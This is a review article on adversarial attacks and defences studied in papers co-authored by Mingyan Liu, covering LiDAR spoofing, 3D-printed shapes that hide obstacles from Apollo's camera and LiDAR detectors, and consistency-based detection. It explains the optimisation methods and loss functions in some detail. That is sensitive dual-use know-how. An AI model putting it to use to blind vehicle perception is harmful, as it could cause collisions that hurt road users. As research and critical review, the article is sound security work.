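# Mingyan Liu's co-authored work on adversarial attacks against autonomous-driving perception

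## The authors, driving perception and the early camera studies

Perception is the part of a self-driving system that turns sensor data into a list of detected objects, which the car uses to decide when to brake and steer. An adversarial attack on perception deliberately changes the car's surroundings, or the signals its sensors receive, so that the software misses or mislabels an obstacle, or reports one where the road is empty. Such an error can cause a collision. Early research on these attacks focused on cameras and showed that a few stickers could make a neural network misread a stop sign. Around 2019, the research expanded to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing the reflections of its own laser pulses.

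Mingyan Liu is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan and has been its dean of engineering since May 15, 2026. University of Michigan Engineering's *Dean Mingyan Liu* lists her fields as sequential decision and learning theory, game theory and incentive mechanisms, with a growing focus on cybersecurity. Attacks on neural networks are peripheral to that work. When University of Michigan Engineering (2026) asked her about the impact of her research, she gave the example of how cyber insurance and software audits influence firms' security decisions. Her clearest tie to the driving papers is Chaowei Xiao, who co-authored all of them and whose dissertation defence she chaired (Xiao, 2020, *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*).

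### Who wrote which paper

Five of Liu's papers are relevant here. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng et al., 2018) proposed a way to detect manipulated street images, and *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng et al., 2019) extended detection to video. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang et al., 2018) fooled image classifiers by deforming 3D objects. The group is best known for the attacks in the other two papers. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao et al., 2019) introduced LiDAR-Adv, which shapes objects so that a LiDAR-based detector misses them. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) introduced MSF-ADV, which hides an object from cameras and LiDAR at once.

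Readers often group these papers with a sixth, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), which Liu did not co-author. In it, Cao, Zhou and colleagues used laser pulses to plant false obstacles in front of a car. The work came largely from Michigan and shares two authors with the LiDAR-Adv paper.

| Work | Venue | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation study, Xiao and colleagues | ECCV 2018 | Xiao, R. Deng, Li, Yu, **Liu**, Song |
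| MeshAdv, Xiao and colleagues | posted 2018, CVPR 2019 | Xiao, D. Yang, J. Deng, **Liu**, Li |
| AdvIT, Xiao and colleagues | ICCV 2019 | Xiao, R. Deng, Li, Lee, Edwards, Yi, Song, **Liu**, Molloy |
| LiDAR-Adv, Cao and colleagues | posted 2019 | Cao, Xiao, D. Yang, Fang, R. Yang, **Liu**, Li |
| Laser study, Cao and colleagues | CCS 2019 | Cao, Xiao, Cyr, Zhou, Park, Rampazzi, Chen, Fu, Mao |
| MSF-ADV, Cao and colleagues | IEEE S&P 2021 | Cao, Wang, Xiao, D. Yang, Fang, R. Yang, Chen, **Liu**, Li |

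Only Xiao and Li co-wrote all five papers with Liu. In footnotes, MeshAdv lists its first two authors as equal contributors, LiDAR-Adv its first three and MSF-ADV its first four. Liu is in none of these groups. Neither the author lists nor the footnotes show who had the ideas or who supervised the work.

### From sensor to driving decision

A camera records colour and texture as a grid of pixels but does not measure distance. LiDAR measures distance by firing light pulses in many directions and detecting each echo with a photodiode. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled about 60 metres out and back, so the surface is about 30 metres away. Each echo becomes one point with three coordinates and an intensity, and all the points from a scan form the point cloud.

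A detector then has to find objects in this data. Modern detectors are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic operations whose parameters engineers fit to labelled examples. For a camera image, the network outputs a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score.

In the laser study, Cao and colleagues describe how Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving platform, processes a point cloud. The software first uses a detailed map to discard points that lie off the road. It then lays a grid of 512 by 512 cells over the area within 60 metres of the car and computes eight features for each cell, such as the number of points in it and their greatest height. From these features, a neural network estimates the probability that each cell belongs to an obstacle. Only cells above 0.5 go on to the next step, so an object whose cells all fall below that threshold never reaches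 the planning module. Apollo groups the remaining cells into candidate obstacles and drops groups with low average confidence. It draws a box around each group that remains and tracks it from one frame to the next. A prediction module then estimates where the tracked obstacles will move, and the planning module decides whether to stop, yield or change lanes.

Most advanced systems use both sensors and combine their results into one set of detections, which is called sensor fusion. Some leave the merging to a neural network, while others, including Apollo, apply hand-written matching and priority rules to the finished detections. Fusion makes up for the weaknesses of each sensor. It is also considered a defence, on the assumption that an attacker cannot mislead every sensor at the same time, which the 2021 paper aimed to disprove.

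### Following a gradient

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a neural network gets it wrong. In the usual formulation, the attacker has a model $M$, an input $x$ and a wrong answer $y'$, and looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min \|x - x'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad M(x') = y'.$$

In words: find the smallest change that produces the chosen mistake. If any mistake will do, the attack is untargeted.

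A toy detector shows how attackers search for such a change. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.30$, and the detector reports an obstacle whenever the score $s = 2a - 3b$ is above zero. The score here is $0.10$, so it reports one. The gradient of the score is $(2, -3)$, so brightening the first pixel raises the score and brightening the second lowers it faster. To hide the obstacle, an attacker darkens the first pixel by 0.03 and brightens the second by 0.03. The score falls to $-0.05$, and the detector no longer reports an obstacle. A real image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, so each can change far less. A real network is also nonlinear, so the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every small step.

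This works only if the system is differentiable, meaning that an optimiser can use its gradients to find which small change to the input helps. Counting the LiDAR points in a cell, for example, is not differentiable. If a point shifts by a millimetre inside its cell, the count stays the same and the gradient is zero, but if the point crosses the border, the count jumps. Either way, the optimiser has no useful gradient to show which direction to move the point.

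The attacker also needs the network's parameters to compute its gradients. An attack that uses knowledge of the model's internals is called white-box, and one without that knowledge is called black-box. Black-box attackers often build the adversarial example on their own model and hope it also works against the target. An attack that succeeds against a model it wasn't built for is said to transfer.

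### MeshAdv: changing the object instead of the image

Direct changes to pixels require access to the camera, which an attacker at the roadside lacks. Earlier physical attacks got around this with printed patches and painted patterns. Xiao and colleagues turned to shape. They took computer models of seven kinds of object, aeroplanes, bicycles and chairs among them, and gave them a uniform surface, so that a classifier had little except shape to go on. (They ran the same attack on surface colour as well, with similar results.)

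Each object is a mesh, a surface made of triangles, and the attack moves the triangles' corners. Working out which way to move them requires gradients that run from the classifier's output back to the corner positions. Photorealistic rendering software generally doesn't provide these gradients. A differentiable renderer does, but it uses simpler physics. The one in MeshAdv assumes matt surfaces lit by directional lights and uniform background light, and it ignores shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. Moving a corner tilts the adjoining triangles, which changes how brightly they are lit and therefore the pixels that the classifier receives. Each of these steps has a gradient, and multiplying the gradients together gives the effect of each corner on the classifier's output.

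The optimiser minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2$$

The first part falls as the classifier's confidence in the attacker's chosen wrong class rises. The second keeps the surface smooth. $\Delta v_i$ is the distance and direction that corner $i$ has moved, and $N(i)$ is the set of corners connected to it. The second part adds a large penalty for a single corner that sticks out but almost none for a gentle swelling that moves a whole neighbourhood. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two parts.

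The researchers attacked two standard image classifiers, DenseNet and Inception-v3. They used only renderings that both networks classified correctly before the attack, then tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other six classes. Shape changes succeeded every time against DenseNet. Against Inception-v3, they succeeded in 99.8% of cases on average and in 98.6% for the hardest target class. In a test with 49 participants, each person saw each image for two seconds and then chose between the true class and the attacker's class. Participants answered correctly 99.29% of the time. This shows that the objects stayed recognisable, but not that the deformation would go unnoticed.

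These success rates come from rendered images. In the tests closest to a real scene, a rendered object was inserted into an outdoor photo, where it kept the detector Yolo-v3 from finding a dog in one case and a bicycle in the other. Success with rendered images also depended on conditions that the attacker controlled. When Xiao and colleagues optimised a shape for five camera angles and tested it from 20 new ones, the success rate was 67% within a 15-degree range of directions and 28% within a 60-degree range. Optimising for 15 angles raised these figures to 79% and 48%. They also rendered the finished shapes in Mitsuba, a photorealistic renderer, with the same camera and lighting. About 60% still caused a mistake, but rarely the one the attacker wanted. These lower rates matter more for driving than the near-perfect ones, because a car approaches an obstacle from a changing angle and in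 uncontrolled light.

### Checking overlapping patches of a street scene

The segmentation study was about defence. A segmentation network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel, and the class depends heavily on the pixel's surroundings. Xiao and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial perturbation, which an attacker tunes on the whole image, should become less effective when the network receives only part of that image. Their detector cuts two random, overlapping patches from an image, runs the network on each and compares the labels where the patches overlap. The labels mostly agree on a clean image but tend to disagree on an adversarial one. The detector repeats this for up to 50 pairs of patches and averages the agreement.

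They tested it on two street-scene datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, with attacks that replaced the network's entire label map. One target was the outline of Hello Kitty, and another, more relevant to safety, was a real street without any cars. The results are given as AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a randomly picked adversarial image as more suspicious than a randomly picked clean one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. On Cityscapes, a single pair of patches gave an AUC of 92% to 97% against one of the two attack methods. With five or more pairs, the AUC was 100%.

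Many defences against adversarial examples have failed once attackers knew about them, so the authors also built attacks that targeted the whole image and a set of random patches together. The patch check's AUC stayed near 100%. A rival check, which compares the network's output before and after blurring, dropped as low as 0% when attackers planned for it. The authors hypothesised that the patch check held up because an attacker cannot prepare for so many possible patches.

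In an independent test, Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, ran the patch check on Cityscapes with four segmentation networks and four kinds of attack. When the attack disturbed the whole image, the AUC was between 89% and 100%. When it altered only part of the image, or aimed only at moving objects such as cars and pedestrians, the AUC fell to between 50% and 71%. These narrower attacks leave most of the label map correct, so the average agreement between patches barely changes. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. The test used smaller patches than the original study, 256 pixels wide instead of 512, which may have lowered the method's accuracy. Still, the check did worst on local attacks, which include stickers and objects placed on the road.

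The segmentation study also reported that its attacks barely transferred, even between networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Later attacks transferred better. In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) rescaled the image at random during each attack step. In one test on everyday photographs, attacks made this way on one network cut another network's accuracy score from 78.6 to 12.2. Their goal was easier, because they only had to cause errors, while the 2018 attacks had to reproduce a chosen picture. In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) still describe transfer as often poor with existing methods and report an average gain of 8.55% from their own.

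### AdvIT: checking one video frame against the last

AdvIT checks for consistency over time. It estimates optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between frames, and uses it to warp earlier frames into a prediction of the current one. The network then processes both the predicted and the actual frame, and AdvIT flags the actual frame as adversarial if the outputs disagree strongly. Xiao and colleagues report detection rates above 95% across segmentation, object detection, human pose estimation and action recognition, with each check taking about 0.03 to 0.4 seconds. The rate stayed almost the same against attackers who knew the method and optimised against the predicted frames too.

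The detection method was less reliable against stronger perturbations in object detection, the task closest to obstacle avoidance. Xiao and colleagues report in their supplement that, with one earlier frame for comparison, the AUC was 98.3% for the faintest perturbation and 83.5% for the strongest. With five earlier frames, the AUC for the strongest was about 95%. The score for object detection compares the positions of boxes and ignores their labels, so it would not change if an attack relabeled a pedestrian without moving the box.

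Later consistency checks have proved vulnerable to attackers who plan for them. *FlyTrap* (2025), a physical attack on camera-based tracking, is designed to stay consistent across space and time and bypasses several such defences, though AdvIT is not among those it lists. A physical object also poses a more basic problem for AdvIT. It appears in earlier frames as well as the current one, so if its shape hides it from the detector in all of them, the outputs agree and AdvIT flags nothing.

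## 2019: attacks on LiDAR by laser and by shape

Two papers from July 2019 attacked Apollo's LiDAR detector. The laser study, which Liu did not co-author, made Apollo report an obstacle on an empty road, while LiDAR-Adv made it miss a real object. Both attacks had to alter the cell features, the summaries Apollo computes for each cell of its grid, because its neural network receives these instead of the point cloud.

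### A false obstacle made of laser pulses

LiDAR spoofing means sending laser pulses at a LiDAR so that it records points where there is no object, or misses real ones. A LiDAR fires its beams in a fixed order, so an attacker who detects one pulse knows when the next ones will leave and can time a fake echo to match any of them. A longer delay puts the false point farther away, and answering a different pulse moves it up, down or sideways.

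Cao and colleagues wanted to create a false obstacle about 5 metres in front of the car, close enough to force an immediate reaction. They assumed a white-box attacker. In indoor tests, they reliably produced about 60 points at once, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. They added the recorded points to road scans that the Apollo team had released, taken in Sunnyvale, California, and ran Apollo's perception software on the combined data.

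The researchers replayed recorded patterns, injected them at 100 different angles around the car and tried 100 random patterns of 160 points each, but spoofing alone never made Apollo report a false obstacle. The spoofed cluster looked little like a vehicle because a real one can return as many as a thousand points, and because the cluster spanned only 8 degrees, which at a distance of 5 metres is about 70 centimetres, less than half the width of a car.

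The false points therefore had to exploit the network's weaknesses. Instead of adjusting each point separately, Cao and colleagues took a recorded pattern and let an optimiser choose three numbers: how far to rotate the pattern around the LiDAR, how far to shift it and how much to stretch its height. The optimiser minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{\text{cells}} (1 - P \cdot O)\, W$$

Here $O$ is the network's estimated probability that a cell belongs to an obstacle, and $P$ is its confidence in the detection. The weight $W$ is largest where the attacker wants the obstacle and decreases with distance from that spot. The loss falls when $O$ and $P$, the two values Apollo later compares with its thresholds, both rise near that spot.

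Following the gradient often failed because the loss was jagged over small changes in the three numbers and almost flat over large ones. Small steps got stuck in the nearest dip, and large steps followed misleading slopes. Cao and colleagues therefore started the optimiser from many combinations of rotation and shift, spread evenly over the target area.

They tested the method on 300 scans and counted a success when Apollo reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead. The strongest attacker, using 60 false points, succeeded about 75% of the time, which is the figure in the paper's abstract. Averaged over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points, the success rate was 43.3%, up from 18.9% without the spread of starting points. Patterns of 60 points that worked on one scan also worked, on average, more than 75% of the time on the next 15 scans, which cover about 1.5 seconds of driving.

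So few spoofed points were enough because Apollo grouped them with real ones. In one successful attack, 20 spoofed points became an obstacle of 283 points, which included reflections from the road surface. Apollo's grid flattens the scene into a view from above and loses much of the height information, so Apollo can group ground points with the false ones. It classified every successfully spoofed obstacle as a vehicle, although the attack's loss function did not specify an obstacle type.

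Cao and colleagues fed the manipulated scans into Apollo 3.0's simulator to see how the car would respond. In the first scenario, a false obstacle appeared in front of a moving car, which braked from 43 km/h to a standstill within a second. In the second, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only from at least 15 metres away, so an attacker who keeps up the false points can hold the car in place and block traffic.

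The simulator has no physics engine, and the simulated car follows the planning module's output exactly. Stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 12 m/s², which is more than most road cars can achieve. The scenarios therefore show Apollo's decisions but not how a real car would move. The researchers also did not aim a laser at the LiDAR of a car on the road, which they name as a major limitation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues write in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) that weather, sensor noise and poor reproducibility often limit spoofing outside the laboratory. They consider adversarial objects the greater threat.

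### Why the object's shape has to change

An attacker can simply leave an adversarial object on the road, without aiming it or using electronics. LiDAR measures distance, so stickers that fool cameras by changing a surface's colour do little to it. Colour can affect the strength of the echo, which Apollo also uses, but Cao and colleagues note in the LiDAR-Adv paper that it is unclear how methods designed for natural light would apply to invisible laser beams. They changed the object's shape instead, as MeshAdv had done to fool cameras.

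An attacker who reshapes an object cannot place LiDAR points freely. Each beam leaves the LiDAR in a set direction and produces a point where it first meets a surface, so reshaping the surface can only slide that point along the beam. The attacker also cannot move points independently, because moving one corner of the object's mesh shifts every point on the adjoining triangles. Earlier attacks on point-cloud networks had added, removed and moved points freely in the data. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, point out that a real LiDAR may be unable to produce the resulting point clouds.

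### From beams to a new shape

LiDAR-Adv starts with a cube, then repeatedly simulates the LiDAR beams, computes the cell features, runs the detector and moves the corners of the mesh.

The beam simulation uses a real scan of a road as its background. Dividing the position of a recorded point $p'$ by its distance from the LiDAR gives the direction of the beam that produced it:

$$r = \frac{p'}{\|p'\|}$$

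Cao and colleagues took the beam angles, about 2,000 horizontal and 60 vertical, from the scan because the sensor's specifications don't include the small fluctuations of a real device. To add a simulated object to the recording of a real road, the program places the object's mesh in the scene and calculates where each beam first meets it. That point replaces the recorded background point only if it is closer to the sensor.

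This step is differentiable. Suppose a triangle has a corner at $v$, and $n$ is the direction perpendicular to its surface. A beam in direction $r$ reaches the triangle's plane at the distance

$$t = \frac{n \cdot v}{n \cdot r}$$

which changes smoothly as the corners move. If a surface facing the LiDAR moves back by a centimetre, the points on it move back by a centimetre too.

After computing the cell features and running the network, the program evaluates a loss:

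$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \left( \sum_{i} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|^2 + \beta \sum_i \|\Delta v_i\|^2 \right)$$

To hide the object, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ adds up the network's confidence over the area the object occupies. The first sum in the brackets is the smoothness term from MeshAdv, and the second penalises moving corners far from where they started. Apollo's later steps, such as grouping cells into obstacles, are not differentiable, so the attack targets the network's output. Apollo discards any group of cells with an average confidence of 0.1 or less, so lowering the confidence far enough removes the object from Apollo's list of obstacles.

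### How a soft count restores the gradient

Counting the points in each cell gives the optimiser no useful gradient. LiDAR-Adv solves this with a soft count, which lets each point count partly towards several cells. For this purpose, the program also divides the grid by height into 3D cells. It then splits every point among the eight cells whose centres surround it. If the cells have sides of length 1, a point at $(x, y, z)$ gives a cell centred at $(a, b, c)$ the share

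$$(1 - |x-a|)\,(1 - |y-b|)\,(1 - |z-c|)$$

The eight shares add up to 1. A cell's soft count is the sum of the shares it receives from all points, so it changes gradually when a point moves.

In the 2021 MSF-ADV paper, Cao and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a point at (0.8, 0.7, 0.1) and a cell centred at (1, 1, 0). The point lies inside the cell because its distances from the centre along the three axes, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, are all less than 0.5. These distances give the cell a share of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. If the point moves 0.01 closer to the centre along the second axis, the share rises to about 0.511, which gives the optimiser a slope to follow.

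But the true value is 1, since Apollo counts the whole point in that cell. The soft count has assigned almost half of it to the neighbours. An object that fools a network fed with such blurred counts may not fool the real software. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced each distance in the formula, such as $|x-a|$, with

$$d = 0.5 + 0.5 \tanh\big(\mu\,(|x-a| - 0.5)\big)$$

The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so $d$ stays close to 0 while the point is well inside the cell and climbs steeply towards 1 as the point crosses the border. The LiDAR-Adv paper uses $\mu = 20$, which makes the share in the example 0.9997.

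The better accuracy weakens the gradient, so moving the point by the same 0.01 now changes the share by about 0.0001 instead of 0.007. LiDAR-Adv therefore also has a version that blends a steep tanh curve with a linear term. An adjustable weight balances accuracy against usable gradients.

The program calculates the other features from the soft count. For example, the mean height of the points in a column of 3D cells is the average of the cells' heights, weighted by their soft counts. Another feature records only whether a cell is empty. Because its value jumps from 0 to 1, the program uses the exact value when it runs the network but the slope of the soft count when it calculates gradients.

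### Results in simulation

Cao and colleagues compared this white-box method with an evolutionary black-box attack that needs no gradients. The evolutionary method creates 500 new meshes by shifting the corners of existing ones at random, keeps the five that score best and repeats the process. It still uses the network's confidence values to rank the meshes, so an attacker who can only watch how the car behaves could not use it. The researchers tested both methods on cubes of two sizes, each in 45 combinations of position and orientation.

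| Method | 50 cm object hidden | 75 cm object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR-Adv, white-box | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary, black-box | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The white-box method did better at both sizes, but with only 45 placements, chance could explain either difference. Its shapes also looked smoother. Larger objects were harder to hide, probably because they reflect more beams and fill more cells. Apollo's cells are about 23 cm wide, so a 50 cm cube parallel to the grid touches three or four cells along each side, and a 75 cm cube touches four or five.

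The same approach can change an object's label. To do this, the optimiser raises the score of the chosen class, lowers that of the true class and keeps the detection confidence high. The method worked in 75% of cases across four simple starting shapes, from 50% for a cylinder to 100% for a sphere. One of the objects registered as a pedestrian.

For the road test, Cao and colleagues needed an object that would stay undetected as the car moved, so they optimised one mesh using the average loss over many positions and orientations. In simulation, such an object remained undetected in 96 of 100 new placements at distances of up to 50 centimetres, and in 91 of 100 between 50 centimetres and a metre. A car travelling at 50 km/h and scanning ten times a second moves farther than that between scans, about 1.4 metres.

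### The drive-by test

The researchers 3D-printed the object at full size, put it on a road and drove past it in a car with a 64-beam LiDAR. They repeated the drive with a plain box of the same size. They then ran the recorded scans through Apollo's LiDAR software, which missed the printed object in all 36 frames and detected the box in 12 of 18.

The box is a weak baseline, because Apollo missed it in a third of the frames even though nobody had optimised its shape. The attack turned an object of a size that Apollo often missed into one that it always missed. The shape almost certainly caused some of the effect, since 36 misses in a row would practically never happen if every frame had an independent one-in-three chance of a miss. But consecutive frames from a drive-by are very similar, so they amount to far fewer than 36 separate trials. The car also passed the two objects at different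 speeds, which is why the numbers of frames differ.

Still, the test showed that a printed shape can remain hidden from a real LiDAR in a moving car. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues explain why this is difficult in *AE-Morpher* (2024). At 50 metres, a LiDAR with an angular resolution of 0.2 degrees places neighbouring points 17.5 centimetres apart, so small bumps can fall between the beams. When the car moves, the beams hit other parts of the object and produce a different point cloud. Optimising for many positions helps, but Zhu and colleagues note that the evidence comes mainly from small objects such as traffic cones and boxes. Some later experiments avoid the problem by keeping the sensor still. In *OBJVanish* (2025), for example, people walked towards a stationary car carrying the LiDAR.

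LiDAR-Adv also attacks each frame separately, whereas Apollo tracks obstacles over time. According to Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, the tracker starts a new track when a detection matches no existing one, so an object detected in only a few frames can still enter the system. If the attack succeeded in 71% of frames and frames were independent, an object would escape detection in ten consecutive frames only about 3% of the time. Real frames are not independent, so this is not a forecast, but it illustrates how much harder it is to hide an object for a whole approach than in one scan. In the drive-by test, Apollo never detected the printed object, so the tracker had no detections to track. However, Apollo was not driving the car, so the test could not show whether it would have braked in time.

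Tu and colleagues criticise LiDAR-Adv for using a small in-house dataset and for optimising each object on only a few specific frames, so that it may not work in other scenes. Cao and colleagues varied the object's position and angle, but they used the same set of beam directions throughout. Their results are therefore better evidence about moving an object within one scene than about using it on another road.

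The Apollo version further limits the result. Cao and colleagues attacked version 2.0, which Baidu had unveiled in January 2018 (Engadget, 2018), about 18 months before the paper appeared. Apollo's *Releases* list new perception algorithms in versions 3.5 and 5.0, and a detector based on PointPillars, a different network design, in version 6.0. In version 9.0, CenterPoint replaced CNNSeg, the type of network that LiDAR-Adv attacked, as the default model.

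An object built for the old network might not fool these successors. When Tu and colleagues tested transfer between PointPillars and PIXOR, another grid-based detector, one pairing had a success rate of 8.2%, compared with 77.3% for objects built for PIXOR and used against it. But an attacker with access to a newer model could rerun the optimisation. PointPillars also sorts points into cells, the kind of step the soft count was designed for.

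## 2021: an object hidden from both camera and LiDAR

An object that Apollo's LiDAR network misses may still appear in the camera image, and sensor fusion can then rely on the camera. For this reason, Cao and colleagues recommended fusion as a defence in the laser study. They called it imperfect because it needs most of the sensors to work correctly, but they expected it to make attacks much harder.

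In the 2021 paper, Cao and colleagues developed MSF-ADV (MSF stands for multi-sensor fusion) to test the assumption behind this defence, that no attacker can fool every sensor at once. Researchers have continued to rely on that assumption. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 48 papers on attacks against driving perception and found that those recommending fusion as a defence often gave no evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven of the 48, including the MSF-ADV paper, presented attacks on systems that combine sensors.

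### Why shape affects both sensors

Earlier attacks each targeted one type of sensor, using stickers against cameras or laser pulses against LiDAR. Nobody had studied whether lasers could also fool a camera-based detector, and an attacker who combined lasers with stickers would have to synchronise two separate attacks.

Changing an object's shape alters both its camera image, as in MeshAdv, and its LiDAR point cloud, as in LiDAR-Adv. MSF-ADV has to find a single deformation that fools both the camera and LiDAR networks, although the change that best fools one may have little effect on the other.

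Cao and colleagues did not change the object's colour. They argue that unusual colours would make the object conspicuous and harder to reproduce in print, and that shape alone was effective enough.

### Searching for the shape

The optimiser starts with the mesh $S$ of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and looks for an altered mesh $S^a$. With the rendering steps left out, the problem is

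$$\min_{S^a}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}_a(t(S^a)) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_r(S^a, S)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|S^a - S\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is a random placement of the object in front of the car, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such placements. $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures the detectors' confidence that an object is there. $\mathcal{L}_r$ contains the smoothness term from MeshAdv and a penalty that keeps the mesh from sinking below the road surface. The condition on the right limits how far each corner of the mesh may move along each axis.

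In every round, the program places the object at a random distance and angle and renders it into a camera image and a LiDAR scan of the same road. It uses the measured positions of the two sensors to put the object in the same spot in both. It then computes the cell features with the soft count from LiDAR-Adv, runs the camera and LiDAR networks, and adds up their confidence values. It uses the gradient of this sum to move the corners, and pulls back any corner that passes the limit.

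In most tests, the limit $\epsilon$ was 2 centimetres along each axis, so a corner could move at most about 3.5 centimetres in a straight line. The corners of the adversarial cones moved about 3.3 centimetres on average, close to that maximum. When Cao and colleagues reduced the limit to 1 centimetre, the success rate for the cone fell from 100% to 93%. At half a centimetre, it was 76%.

### Why both detectors had to miss the object

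The researchers attacked models from Apollo and from Autoware.AI, another open-source driving platform. Both platforms run separate camera and LiDAR networks, then merge their final detections using hand-written rules, which are not differentiable.

Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an attack as successful only if both networks missed the object. If a platform reports an obstacle whenever either network detects one, the attack succeeds only when both miss it. If the platform requires both networks to agree, one miss is enough. An object that both networks miss goes unreported under either rule, so the measured success rate is a lower bound on the success rate under any rule that merges finished detections, at least within a single frame.

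### Tests on recorded street scenes

For the main digital test, the researchers used KITTI, a public dataset of camera and LiDAR recordings from real roads. They chose 100 single-frame scenes for each type of object and kept only those in which the tested models detected the unaltered object. They then rendered the adversarial object 7 metres ahead of the car.

The four model pairs combined two LiDAR networks, from Apollo 2.5 and 5.5, with two camera networks, the one in Apollo 5.5 and YOLO v3, which Autoware.AI includes. The objects were a cone 1 metre high, a bench, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in.

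| LiDAR network | Camera network | Cone | Bench | Toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 91% |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLO v3 | not tested | 100% | 93% |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100% | not tested | 96% |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLO v3 | not tested | 100% | 97% |

The toy car was the hardest object to hide, and cars are common in detectors' training data. The newest Apollo pair resisted the attack best, though only by a few percentage points.

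To check whether any deformation of this size would have worked, the researchers randomly moved the cone's corners by a similar average distance, which hid the cone in 8% of the scenes. They also tried a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search like the one in the LiDAR-Adv paper. It succeeded in 9% of the scenes after trying 2,000 shapes per scene, twice as many as MSF-ADV. The gradient method made as much progress in 133 attempts as the genetic algorithm did in 2,000.

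The evolutionary search had come much closer to the gradient method in 2019. Knowing the gradients mattered far more in the new task because it was harder. The search had to fool two networks and could move each corner by only 2 centimetres per axis.

The attack's success also depended on the accuracy of those gradients. In a test on 20 scenes, the success rate fell from 100% to 75% when the researchers made the soft count change more gradually at cell borders, and to 60% when they made it change more abruptly. LiDAR-Adv involved the same trade-off between accuracy and usable gradients.

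The attack also had to work as the car approached and its view of the cone changed. Cao and colleagues placed the cone at random positions in three distance ranges between 5 and 35 metres, within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre. After they optimised the shape for many placements, both networks missed the cone in more than 95% of cases in each range, compared with about 80% without this step. Even at the higher rate, the networks could occasionally detect the cone as the car approached, and these tests examined each position separately.

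Toy cars built to fool one pair of models also fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time on average. This figure overstates how well the attack transfers to unfamiliar software, because the four pairs are combinations of only four networks. In eight of the twelve possible transfers, the old and new pairs share a network. On their project page, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that models from two driving platforms may be too few for general conclusions.

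### Would people notice the cone?

The researchers surveyed 105 people with driving experience, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants looked at street photos with a rendered red cone that was normal, adversarial or one of two visibly broken shapes. About 60% accepted the adversarial cone as a valid traffic cone. Fewer accepted the broken cones, and participants were less likely to pick the adversarial cone as the most abnormal than the broken ones.

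But only about 60% accepted the normal cone as valid either. Cao and colleagues suspect that the rendered colours and shading did not match the photos. If so, many participants may have been judging the rendering, which would make the survey a weak test of whether they could see the deformation. The survey supports the claim that the altered cone looked no stranger than the normal one in still images on a screen, but it doesn't show how people would react to a printed cone on the road.

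### Printed objects on a road and on a tabletop

Early in the project, the researchers had access to a car with a 64-beam LiDAR. They printed a rock-like adversarial cube, about 75 centimetres on each side, and drove around it on a quiet road. Apollo 2.5's LiDAR network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames and a plain box of the same size in 84 of 99. The box is a stronger baseline here than in LiDAR-Adv's drive-by test, but consecutive frames are again not independent trials.

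The paper reports only LiDAR results from this test because, Cao and colleagues explain, they lost access to the car. The researchers' project page and a University of California, Irvine news article, *New Security Threat for Self-Driving Cars* (2021), say that the camera network also missed the cube, but neither gives a count for the camera.

They therefore tested both sensors in their laboratory on a miniature road made of printed paper. The cone was 15 centimetres high, at a scale of 1:6.67. An iPhone took the pictures, and a 16-beam LiDAR recorded the point clouds, which the researchers enlarged to full size before running Apollo's networks.

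They tried 20 random positions. The software detected the normal cone at 19 of them, while the adversarial cone evaded both networks at 18. They had optimised the adversarial cone for the two Apollo 5.5 networks. When they replaced the LiDAR network with the one from Apollo 2.5, the adversarial cone evaded detection at 17 positions, but this pair of networks also missed the normal cone at 4. The attack succeeded at 14 of the 16 positions where the pair detected the normal cone.

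The miniature test shows that one printed shape can mislead both a real camera and a real LiDAR, but it is less informative about driving. Enlarging the point cloud also enlarges any error in the LiDAR's distance measurements, so the data may differ from a full-size scan. The object was also very close to the sensors, at the equivalent of 3 to 3.5 metres on a real road. The researchers chose this area because the software detected the normal cone most reliably there.

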